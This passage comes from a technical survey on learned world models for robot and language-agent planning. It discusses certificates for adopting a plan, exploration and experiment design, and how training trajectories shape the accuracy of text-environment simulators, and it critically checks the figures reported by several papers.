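| Rollout only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| Explore only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Ensemble lower bound | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE, 4 videos per action | 0.385 | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| CURE, 16 videos per action | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

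The ensemble also used 4 videos per action, so the fairest comparison is with the first CURE row. In that row, CURE's regret is 10 per cent lower than the ensemble's at low support, 19 per cent lower at partial support and 5 per cent lower at high support. CURE achieves this with one world model at decision time, but most of its improvement over the standard model at low support comes from the new clips.

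### What the certificate assumes

CURE commits to one action per scene, which removes a difficulty that most planners face. Mittal and Gupta show that the ratio between a new policy's data and the old policy's data has two factors:

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)} \times \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_b(s)$ are the frequencies with which the two policies visit state $s$. In CURE, the planner's actions don't affect the distribution of scenes, so the first factor is 1. When a planner acts repeatedly, its actions change which states it visits later, and CURE's certificate has no term for that change.

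The error estimate is another weak point. CURE fits a regression to the model's errors on held-out clips collected under the behaviour policy. At low support, only 1 clip in 200 shows anything other than the default action, so the regression has little evidence about the actions that matter most. If it underestimates the error for those actions, a bad decision can pass.

The certificate also assumes that the scene contains everything that influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. Suppose an operator pushed gently whenever the table was wet, but the water was not visible on camera. The model would then attribute some of the effect of the wet table to the gentle push, and held-out clips from the same operator would not reveal the mistake. For the real Language-Table videos, Kim and colleagues used a separate model to score the outcomes of untaken actions because they could not execute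 them, so the simulated tasks provide stronger evidence.

### Why a failure does not reveal its cause

When a plan fails, an engineer has to decide whether to improve the planner or the model. Zhu and colleagues define the two contributions by imagining that the same planner had a perfect model. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy it chose with the learned model, $\pi^\circ$ the policy it would have chosen with a perfect one, and $J^*$ the best achievable return. Then

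$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J^* - J(\pi^\circ)}_{\text{planner}} + \underbrace{J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{model}}$$

The model's part can be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes steers a poor planner towards a good action.

Passive experience provably cannot separate the two parts, however much of it there is. Suppose a robot can choose among three pushes, and success is worth 1. The first push always fails, the second succeeds with an unknown probability $p$, and the third always succeeds. The planner considers only the first two. Its model predicts that every push will fail, so the planner breaks the tie by choosing the first.

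The robot therefore always makes the first push and fails. With a perfect model, it would have chosen the second push and earned $p$ on average, so the model accounts for $p$ of the loss and the planner for $1-p$. The recordings are the same for every value of $p$, so any estimate of the planner's share from them has a worst-case error of at least 0.5, which is no better than always guessing one half.

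Checking the model against the recordings would not help, because it predicts the first push correctly. As in the feedback example, the missing information is about actions the system never takes. Repeated trials of the second push would reveal $p$. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed in one untried action. Attribution was 50.25 per cent accurate from passive data and reached 100 per cent with enough targeted trials.

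### Promoting a candidate over a reference

Dual-Frontier starts from a reference behaviour and changes it only when the evidence for a candidate is strong enough, without trying to identify what caused a failure. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) proposed a similar approach, using the learned policy in states where the improvement is large or the model error is small, and the baseline policy elsewhere.

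Let $S$ be the estimated advantage of the candidate according to the model, $B$ a bound on the model's error in that advantage, and $\xi$ a bound on the estimation error from using a limited number of rollouts. Dual-Frontier adopts the candidate only if

$$T = S - B - \xi > 0$$

If $S = 0.30$, $B = 0.15$ and $\xi = 0.05$, the margin is 0.10 and the candidate replaces the reference. If $B$ were 0.28, the margin would be negative, and Dual-Frontier would keep the reference and gather data to check the model, although a negative margin doesn't show that the candidate is harmful. If $S$ is no larger than $\xi$, Dual-Frontier defers the comparison because the apparent advantage may be sampling noise.

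Unlike CURE's certificate, this rule extends to planners that act repeatedly. At each step, it compares following the reference policy throughout with taking the candidate action first and then following the reference policy. If the bounds hold in every state, a policy that switches to the candidate action only when the margin is positive has an expected return at least as high as the reference policy's.

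However, the bounds grow quickly with the horizon. With ten steps left, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a total variation error of at most 0.01 everywhere, the general bound allows each action's value to be off by up to 0.45. The candidate therefore needs a predicted advantage of more than 0.9, when the largest possible return is 10.

Small advantages also take many trials to certify. Suppose the reference succeeds half the time, and the candidate succeeds with probability $0.5 + \gamma$ in one possible world and $0.5 - \gamma$ in another. A rule that chooses correctly with probability 95 per cent in both worlds needs at least 17 trials if $\gamma = 0.1$, but about 1,660 if $\gamma = 0.01$. The number of trials grows as $1/\gamma^2$.

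In worlds with few states, one audit of every state and action can support many later comparisons, including ones chosen after seeing the audit. In one simulation, a shared audit used 664 real queries for 200 comparisons, while auditing each comparison separately took 350,400.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on 11,520 planning requests in simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions. Accepting every candidate with a positive predicted advantage caused harm in 5.10 per cent of cases, against 0.30 per cent under Dual-Frontier's rule. With little data, the certificate sometimes rejected every candidate.

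### Calibrating the error in a decision

Outside small simulated worlds, $B$ has to come from past cases. Dual-Frontier applies split-conformal calibration to the error in a predicted advantage. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) instead calibrates the error in the predicted next state and keeps planned states inside a region that contains most of the calibration states.

For each of $n$ calibration requests, an engineer measures the error $e_j$ between the predicted and real advantage and subtracts an uncertainty score $u(x_j)$ fitted on separate data. Let $q_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest of these differences. The bound for a new request $x$ is

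$$B(x) = \max\{0,\; u(x) + q_{(k)}\}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 requests and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is again 90. If the 90th smallest difference is 0.12 and the new request has an uncertainty score of 0.05, then $B = 0.17$. The guarantee holds even if the score is inaccurate, but a poor score makes the bound unnecessarily wide for many requests.

If the estimation bound $\xi$ fails with probability at most $\delta$, the probability that Dual-Frontier adopts a candidate that brings no improvement is at most $\alpha + \delta$. This probability is a share of all requests, not of adopted candidates. If $\alpha + \delta = 0.1$ and Dual-Frontier adopts a candidate on 20 per cent of requests, the guarantee still allows up to half of the adopted candidates to bring no improvement.

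The calibration requests and the new request must also be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A request includes the world model, the reference policy and the procedure that proposes candidates, so changing any of these can invalidate the bound. For example, a stronger search may find candidates whose advantages the model overestimates more than it did during calibration. Mittal and Gupta's reweighting can correct for some such shifts.

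Calibration also requires the real outcomes of both the candidate and the reference. A benchmark with an answer key provides them, but a robot would have to return to the same starting state and try both.

### Tool use by language models

Zhu and colleagues applied the rule to language-model agents that call software tools. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B proposed a call. A language world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, then proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. Every selection rule chose between the same two calls, the original and the revision. The researchers used 20 per cent of the requests for calibration and the rest for the scores below.

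| Agent | Benchmark | Original call | Always the revision | Dual-Frontier, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BFCL v4 | 69.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama | API-Bank | 65.0% | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| Llama | NexusRaven | 56.3% | 63.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen | BFCL v4 | 76.4% | 21.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen | API-Bank | 71.3% | 67.5% | 98.9% |
| Qwen | NexusRaven | 74.2% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

Always following the world model made results worse in four of the six cases. On BFCL v4, a test of function calling, it cut the success rate by more than two thirds for both agents.

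The success rates reported for Dual-Frontier on BFCL v4 are inconsistent with the paper's other figures. With Llama, the rule adopted the revision on 55.6 per cent of requests and kept the original call on the other 44.4 per cent. The revisions succeeded on 22.5 per cent of all requests, so even if every original call it kept was correct, the success rate could not exceed 66.9 per cent. The paper reports 78.1 per cent. With Qwen, the same calculation gives a limit of 68.3 per cent, but the paper reports 79.4 per cent.

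A simpler rule in the study, based on the model's stated confidence, has the same problem. On API-Bank with Llama, it adopted 99.6 per cent of the revisions, so its success rate should be close to the 66.7 per cent achieved by always revising, but the paper reports 88.6 per cent. These conflicts make the benchmark gains from selective revision unreliable.

The estimation error is also a practical obstacle. The tool-use version scores each revision's advantage between −1 and 1 and averages $L$ repeated evaluations, with

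$$\xi = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, ten evaluations give $\xi = 0.77$, so only a revision with a nearly perfect predicted advantage could pass. Reducing $\xi$ to 0.1 would take about 600 evaluations per request.

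## Collecting the data that is missing

When a certificate fails because an action has too few recordings, more search won't help, and the robot has to collect more recordings of that action. CURE collects whatever recordings each action lacks, which works for a short list of one-off actions. But when a system acts repeatedly, each action also affects which states come next, and some gaps in the data matter far more to the planner than others.

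### Which errors to shrink first

Statisticians have studied such choices for over a century under the name *optimal experiment design*. For a linear model, the inputs determine the matrix $V$ from the least-squares formula, and therefore the shape of the confidence ellipsoid. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, compare several ways to choose the inputs:

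- *Weakest-direction design* maximises the smallest eigenvalue of $V$, which shortens the ellipsoid's longest axis.
- *Average-error design* minimises $\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1})$, which is proportional to the average squared error of the parameters.
- *Task design* minimises $\operatorname{tr}(HV^{-1})$, where $H$ measures how fast the control cost rises when a planner designs its controller for slightly wrong parameters.

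Suppose a machine has two separate parts, each with one unknown parameter, and the noise variance is 1. The first part settles slowly, so a test signal builds up in it. A unit of signal power sent to the first part adds 9 to $v_1$, that part's entry in $V$, while a unit sent to the second adds only 1 to $v_2$. The engineer has 100 units of power to divide between them. Parameter errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ add $81e_1^2 + e_2^2$ to the control cost, an average of $81/v_1 + 1/v_2$.

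| Design | Power to parts 1 and 2 | Variance of $e_1$ | Variance of $e_2$ | Added control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest direction | 10 and 90 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.91 |
| Average error | 25 and 75 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.37 |
| Task | 75 and 25 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.16 |

The first two designs give most of the power to the second part because it is hard to excite, even though errors there do little harm. Both therefore do worse here than an equal split, which requires no design and would give a loss of 0.20.

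Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that ignoring the task when collecting data can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. In another of their examples, all state variables respond alike, but one affects the cost more than the others. With $d$ state variables, the extra cost under task design is lower than under the other two designs by a factor of order $d$, and lower than under the best random Gaussian inputs by a factor of order $d^2$.

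The best experiment design depends on the parameters that the experiment is supposed to measure, so the TOPLE algorithm works in rounds. It starts by applying random inputs and fitting a model. In each later round, it computes the best periodic inputs for the current model within a limit on average power, and applies them for twice as long as in the previous round. For stable linear systems, smooth costs and long enough recordings, no strategy with the same power limit can beat TOPLE by more than constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case over nearby systems. In simulations of 60,000 steps, TOPLE beat the designs that ignored the task, even though those were computed from the true parameters and TOPLE had to learn them.

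### Inputs that steer and inform

A robot at work cannot always stop to run an experiment. Each input both steers the system and determines what the planner will learn. Control engineers call the problem of choosing inputs for both purposes *dual control*.

In the feedback example, the cautious choice was to keep the old controller, which would never reveal the sign of $b$.

In a simpler system, the next state is $x' = x + bu + w$, where $u$ is the input, $b$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and the noise $w$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The state starts at 1, and the cost is the sum of its squares after each of two steps. If a planner ignores what it could learn about $b$, any input is as likely to hurt as to help, so it applies no input at either step and its average cost is about 2.0.

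Now suppose the planner starts with an input of 0.5. The state moves to about 1.25 or 0.75, which reveals the sign of $b$ more than 99 per cent of the time. The input adds 0.06 to the average cost of the first step, but the planner can then bring the state close to zero, so the total cost is about 1.1.

An exact solution has to plan over everything the planner might learn, which is impractical beyond small problems. Methods that need less computation add a test signal or favour actions that might turn out well.

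Wagenmaker and colleagues show for the linear quadratic regulator that a learner that keeps its losses low while collecting data gets poor data for designing the final controller. Its inputs approach the optimal rule $u = K^*x$, so the data determine little more than the combination $a + bK^*$. When the objective penalizes inputs, choosing the best $K$ requires knowing $a$ and $b$ separately. The lowest total loss that a learner can guarantee over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt T$, and any learner that achieves it ends with a controller whose extra cost is at least of order $1/\sqrt T$. A dedicated experiment can reduce this to order $1/T$, which is 100 times smaller after 10,000 steps, ignoring constants.

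### Reaching states that random inputs miss

In a nonlinear system, the missing data may come from states that random inputs almost never reach. Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, describe a system whose state is a vector with $d$ components. Each step halves the state and adds the input, a vector of length at most 1. If the state is longer than 1.5, a different, unknown rule applies.

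A constant input of length 1 takes the state's length from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so three steps are enough to reach the unknown region. Random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, which keeps the state's length near 1.15. The expected number of steps they need to reach the unknown region grows exponentially with the dimension $d$.

Their method applies to systems of the form $x_{t+1} = A\phi(x_t,u_t) + w_t$, with known features $\phi$ and an unknown matrix $A$. It repeats three steps:

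1. Find the direction in feature space that the data have excited least. Use the current model to plan a trajectory that ends with features pointing strongly that way, or at any features with a high $\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi$.
2. Follow that trajectory on the real system, correcting for noise at each step. If an input with a high $\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi$ becomes available on the way, take it and stop.
3. Fit the model again to all the data.

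The plan relies on a model that is wrong in exactly the places of interest, so the real system may miss its target. Mania and colleagues prove that each attempt still yields at least one informative measurement, because the system can stray far from the plan only by passing through poorly known features. For long recordings, and apart from constants and logarithms, the error is at most

$$\frac{b_w}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{(d+k)\,H}{T}}$$

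where $b_w$ limits the noise, $k$ is the number of features, $H$ is the longest planned trajectory and $\alpha$ measures how strongly an input sequence can excite any chosen direction. With one guaranteed measurement per trajectory, $T$ steps count as only $T/H$.

The theorem assumes small noise, smooth and bounded features, and enough initial data to roughly follow a plan. It also assumes that the planner can solve a search problem that is intractable in general. The abrupt switch in the example violates the smoothness condition, so Mania and colleagues check their assumptions on a smoothed version.

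### Seeking disagreement

A pessimistic planner subtracts ensemble disagreement from the reward, whereas an exploring agent can use it as the reward.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) describes Plan2Explore, which trains an exploration policy inside the world model to reach states where the ensemble's members disagree. The agent then runs this policy in the real environment and trains the model on the resulting data. Disagreement is measured between the members' average predictions, so it should fade once they have learned the average outcome, even if the outcome is random. An agent rewarded for prediction error instead would keep returning to a patch of dust where the block stops unpredictably. Plan2Explore can still miss errors that all members share.

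Rigter and colleagues add a choice of environment. Their method, WAKER, trains one world model on many versions of an environment, such as terrain of varying steepness or rooms with different numbers of blocks. The agent doesn't know during collection which task it will face. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the later search inside the model is perfect, then for every task

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{explore}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)\big]$$

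where the average follows the policy that seeks out the largest model error. The proof applies the simulation lemma to the best real policy and to the model's choice, then replaces both with this worst case. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 allows a regret of about 40 out of 100, so the bound is better as a motivation than as a guarantee. It suggests collecting data in whichever environment has the largest error.

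WAKER estimates that error from disagreement along imagined rollouts, which start from real recorded states. It picks an environment at random in 20 per cent of episodes, so that it eventually samples them all, and otherwise favours environments with high estimated error. The table gives average scores on the worst 10 of 100 test environments.

| Task | Random environments, random actions | WAKER, random actions | Random environments, Plan2Explore | WAKER, Plan2Explore | Hardest environment only, Plan2Explore |
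|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Sorting blocks with a car | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Walking on rough terrain | 224 | 244 | 749 | 818 | 543 |
| Hopping on rough terrain | 10 | 9 | 279 | 342 | 223 |

On these tasks, choosing informative actions made a larger difference than choosing informative environments. Collecting data only in the hardest environment usually did badly, because a model can't learn the easier cases from it. Rigter and colleagues also tried a hand-designed mixture that favoured complex environments. It roughly matched WAKER on the terrain tasks but did worse on the block tasks.

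### Why imagined rollouts add no evidence

WAKER's imagined rollouts help decide where to collect data, but the world model learns only from real trajectories. If an engineer added a model's own predictions to its training data, they would teach it nothing about the world. For least squares, this is easy to prove. The real data satisfy $\sum_t x_{t+1}\phi_t^\top = \hat\theta V$. Imagined steps with features $\tilde\phi$ have the outcomes $\hat\theta\tilde\phi$, so with $\tilde V = \sum\tilde\phi\tilde\phi^\top$ the new estimate is

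$$(\hat\theta V + \hat\theta\tilde V)(V + \tilde V)^{-1} = \hat\theta$$

Counting imagined steps as data leaves the estimate unchanged but enlarges the matrix that determines the error bars, so the error bars shrink. In the feedback example, 10,000 real steps with the weak test signal gave $b$ a standard error of 0.1. If the engineer adds 10,000 imagined steps with a signal ten times stronger, the formula gives a standard error of 0.01 for the same estimate, which may be wrong. Imagined rollouts are still useful for working out what a model implies, as when MBPO trains a policy on them.

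### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

The most direct way to find out which states a planner reaches is to execute its actions. Agrawal and colleagues call one such method *online world modelling*. They take the start and goal of a recorded trajectory, have a gradient planner propose actions, run those actions in the simulator, and train the model further on the resulting states. This provides new transitions that are real as far as the simulator is accurate.

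The other method, *adversarial world modelling*, collects no new data. It shifts each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the original next state. This assumes that a slightly different push has the same outcome, which is reasonable along a face of the block but may be wrong near a corner.

The table shows success rates over 50 problems per task, with replanning. The CEM column uses the original model.

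| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Online training, which adds new transitions, helped the gradient planner only on PointMaze, while adversarial training, which perturbs old ones, helped on all three tasks. On PushT, the original model was less accurate on planned trajectories than on recorded ones. Online training made it more accurate on the planned ones but did not raise the success rate, so missing data probably was not what limited the gradient planner on that task. Adversarial training also made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, which helps gradient-based search.

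The comparison doesn't settle which kind of data is better. Online training used 6,000 new trajectories on PushT and 500 on PointMaze, whereas adversarial training perturbed the full set of recordings. The Wall recordings also contain the faulty position labels described earlier. And the new transitions did help CEM somewhat, even though it doesn't use gradients. In the paper's first version, online training raised CEM's success rate from 90 to 96 per cent on PointMaze and from 82 to 90 per cent on Wall, but didn't change it on PushT.

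*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* uses a longer loop to correct the model that predicted successful grasps when the gripper had missed the cube. Its planner, RP1, is a network trained inside the world model to improve action sequences. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the trained planners for 3,600 episodes, half with goals 25 steps away and half with goals 100 steps away.
2. Mix the new episodes equally with the original expert data and train the world model on the mixture for one pass. An extra loss term keeps its image encoder close to the previous version.
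3. Train the planner again inside the corrected model.

For goals 25 steps away, training on the added episodes raised the success rate from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with the world model LeWM and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another, PLDM. PLDM's gain eliminated over half of its failures. Doing nothing succeeds 56 per cent of the time on this task. False grasps became much rarer in LeWM. A second round of data collection raised PLDM's validation score from 83.3 to 90.3 per cent, while LeWM's fell slightly from 93.0 to 92.8. The experiment does not compare these episodes with an equal number chosen in some other way, so part of the gain may come simply from having more data.

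### What the planner never tries

Repeatedly collecting data with the planner and retraining the model corrects optimistic errors, because the planner acts on them and fails. Pessimistic errors can persist indefinitely, because the planner avoids the actions that would correct them. Suppose three pushes actually succeed 60, 80 and 30 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 60, 40 and 90. The planner tries the third push, and retraining on the results lowers its predicted success rate to 30. The planner then switches to the first push, which performs as predicted, so it never tries the second, even though that push is the best of the three.

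More rounds would only add recordings of the first push. To find the best push, the loop has to include some actions that the planner would not choose, selected either at random, as in WAKER's choice of environments, or where the model is uncertain.

### The price of exploration

Test signals disturb the system, but in the feedback example the benefit of the data they provide can outweigh the disturbance. A signal of standard deviation $s$ raises the average squared state by $0.39s^2$ per step. The standard error of $b$ depends only on $s^2T$, so a given precision requires the same total disturbance whether the signal is strong and brief or weak and long.

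Estimating $b$ with a standard error of 0.01 adds a total of 39 to the control cost. The best controller saves about 0.0056 per step compared with the old one, so it takes about 7,000 steps to make up for the experiment. A standard error of 0.05 adds only 1.6, which takes about 280 steps to make up. The remaining error in $b$ would typically raise the control cost by less than half a per cent, so the extra precision is hardly worthwhile.

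Some states are too dangerous to visit just to collect data. A limit on input power, like TOPLE's, doesn't keep the block on the table, and a method that seeks the least-known region may push the block towards the edge. One precaution is to approach the edge in steps. Suppose the block is 5 centimetres from the edge and the model predicts that it will move as far as the arm pushes. In recorded pushes of 2 centimetres, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.1 centimetres, and the engineer assumes that this maximum error grows by at most 0.5 centimetres for each extra centimetre pushed.

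A 4-centimetre push could then move the block 5.1 centimetres, which is too far. A 3-centimetre push could move it at most 3.6 centimetres. If recordings of the 3-centimetre push again show errors of at most 0.1 centimetres, the farthest a 4-centimetre push could move the block drops to 4.6 centimetres, which is acceptable. This procedure's safety depends on the assumed limit, which would not hold if the block suddenly tipped over.

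WAKER, online world modelling and the RP1 loop all collected their data in simulators, where a failed episode uses only computing time. On a real robot, running 3,600 episodes per round would also wear the hardware and require supervision and a scene reset for each episode.

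## What training trajectories teach language models about an environment

Software environments are much cheaper to record than robots, because an agent can play a text game or browse a simulated shop thousands of times without wearing anything out. If such an environment communicates only in text, a language model can serve as its world model without any change to its architecture. The input is the history $h_t$ of actions and responses so far, plus a proposed action $a_t$. The model then generates the environment's next response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the real response consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, fine-tuning on recorded trajectories minimises

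$$-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_j \mid h_t,\, a_t,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\big)$$

Pretraining applies the same loss to general text. According to Zhu, this may already teach a model something about what actions do, and training on interaction records improves that knowledge.

### Five text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured the improvement in five environments:

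- ALFWorld is a household with chores such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.
- ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory building with tasks such as measuring the melting point of tin.
- TextWorld generates adventure games with rooms, keys and locked doors.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description.
- StableToolBench consists of single calls to software tools, such as looking up a country's bank codes.

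The behaviour policy was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the data include both its failures and its successes. It produced 40,000 trajectories for each of the first three environments and 70,000 for WebShop, or 16 to 19 per training game. StableToolBench supplied 160,000 recorded calls. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on these data and compared them with larger models that received either instructions alone or instructions with three examples. The table shows how often the predicted response matched the real one exactly.

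| World model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

Part of the gain comes from learning the format. Three examples were enough to raise GPT-5's score in ScienceWorld from 13 to 49 per cent. Exact matching also rejects a correct description of a TextWorld kitchen if its wording differs from the reference.

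Other errors come from missing facts. When asked for Japanese bank codes, one fine-tuned model returned a well-formed list of invented banks and codes. A model can learn the format of an answer from recorded calls, but not the contents of a database that those calls never queried.

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the world model a description of the hidden starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards. Each ALFWorld game places its objects at random, so no training set could reveal what a particular cupboard holds. The description also makes new layouts easier, because the model can apply familiar rules to it instead of guessing the layout. In ALFWorld rooms or layouts absent from training, plans made in the Qwen model succeeded about 55 per cent of the time in the real game, compared with 57 per cent for agents that played it directly.

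Accuracy in the three rule-based environments stopped improving at about 20,000 trajectories. In WebShop it kept rising until about 70,000, and in StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000. Larger models also helped mainly in these last two environments. Even where more GPT-4o trajectories no longer improve accuracy on the held-out steps, the data may not cover actions GPT-4o rarely takes.

### Replaying plans in the real environment

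Chu and colleagues distinguish a one-step predictor from a simulator whose rollouts can support decisions. To test for the second, Li and colleagues let an agent play a whole game against the world model, then replayed its actions in the real environment. Their *consistency ratio* is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate of the same agent in the real environment}}$$

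Across seven agents, the ratio for the fine-tuned Qwen model averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. The main difficulty in WebShop was inventing realistic search results. When rollouts started from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio compares totals, so it can hide disagreement about individual tasks. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same WebShop model on 200 tasks with a weaker agent, Qwen3-8B. The agent solved 29 tasks in the real shop, and its replayed actions solved 24, for a ratio of 0.83, but only 10 tasks were solved both ways. The ratio can also exceed 1 if the replayed actions solve more tasks than the agent solved directly.

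Test settings also affect the ratio. Li and colleagues reported WebShop ratios of 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5. Huang and colleagues removed random sampling from the models' outputs and got 0.92 and 0.91. The agents' real success rates also differed between the two papers, so sampling may not explain the whole gap.

### Data from one agent or from four

Li and colleagues noticed that the weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, often had low ratios: 0.70 in ScienceWorld, 0.71 in TextWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. They suggest that weaker agents take actions unlike those in GPT-4o's trajectories. To test whether broader data would help, they trained one ScienceWorld model on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 from each of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

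| Agent | In the four-agent data? | Real success | Replay success, one-agent data | Ratio | Replay success, four-agent data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 24.0% | 18.0% | 0.75 | 18.0% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 35.0% | 26.7% | 0.76 | 26.7% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 68.2% | 59.5% | 0.87 | 60.0% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 66.0% | 57.4% | 0.87 | 49.7% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 12.6% | 6.2% | 0.49 | 10.3% | 0.81 |
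| GPT-4-turbo | no | 36.8% | 39.0% | 1.06 | 42.6% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 43.4% | 36.4% | 0.84 | 36.4% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 56.0% | 51.8% | 0.92 | 45.6% | 0.82 |

The average ratio for the four agents in neither dataset rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behaviour in the training data is crucial. These results are only weak evidence for that. The replay percentages are consistent with about 195 test games, so GPT-4o-mini's rise from 0.49 to 0.81 is a change from 12 successes to 20. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.4 games. Claude's ratio fell although the second dataset included its own trajectories, and its drop from 112 successes to 97 has a standard error of about 10. Both changes are about 1.5 standard errors. Eight comparisons would produce about one gap of that size by chance, so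 two are not surprising.

The average also weights every agent's ratio equally, so GPT-4o-mini accounts for the entire increase. In total, the four unseen agents' replayed plans succeeded 260 times with the one-agent model and 263 times with the four-agent model. More data from GPT-4o alone may also help, since GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.70 with 40,000 GPT-4o trajectories.

The mixture had a much clearer effect on how optimistic the model was. In the one-agent model, the unseen agents appeared to succeed 26 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent on replay. In the four-agent model, they appeared to succeed 43 per cent of the time but still managed only 34 per cent on replay. One possible reason is that GPT-5 and Claude succeed about twice as often as GPT-4o, so the mixed data contain more successful endings. The added optimism could make model exploitation worse when a planner uses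 the model.

TextWorld provides stronger evidence that a lack of failures in the data makes a world model too optimistic. GPT-4o solves about 99 per cent of TextWorld games, so its trajectories contain very few failures. Huang and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B, a very weak agent, play 200 games against a world model trained on GPT-4o's trajectories. The agent solved none of them in the real environment, but the world model reported success in 85. With GPT-5 as the agent, the world model and the real environment agreed on all 200.

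### Checking a purchase before making it

In WebShop, a purchase ends the episode, so the agent cannot correct a mistake. Li and colleagues had the world model predict the result of each purchase before the agent made it. The agent went ahead if the model predicted success and kept shopping otherwise. They varied the maximum number of these checks per episode.

| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
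|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Success rose for all seven agents tested at every limit. Most of the gains are no larger than the standard error of such a comparison, which is 4 to 5 points for a mid-range agent with 200 games. GPT-4-turbo's gain of 15.6 points is the exception.

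Most agents gained less from 50 checks than from a smaller number. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and push its behaviour away from the training data. Selection may also contribute. If the model has an independent 5 per cent chance of approving each bad purchase, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that proposes 50 has a 92 per cent chance.

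Li and colleagues also used the world model to train agents. In ScienceWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated trajectories did about as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones, and combining the two sets worked better than either alone. In another experiment, training an agent to predict the environment's responses before training it to act raised its final success rate in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

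### Random walks and optimal plans

The mixture of agents in ScienceWorld changed several things at once. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) on equal numbers of three kinds of plans: random sequences of valid actions, random sequences that never return to an earlier state, and what they call optimal plans, produced by a conventional solver. The tasks were Blocksworld, where an arm stacks blocks, and Logistics, where aeroplanes deliver packages.

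These models generate whole plans and don't predict the environment's responses. To test whether the models had learned the rules, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action. A model passed if it gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. They also tested the Blocksworld models, trained on problems with 3 to 5 blocks, on larger problems.

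| Training plans | Passed, Blocksworld | Passed, Logistics | Reached goal, 6 blocks | Reached goal, 8 blocks | No invalid action, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
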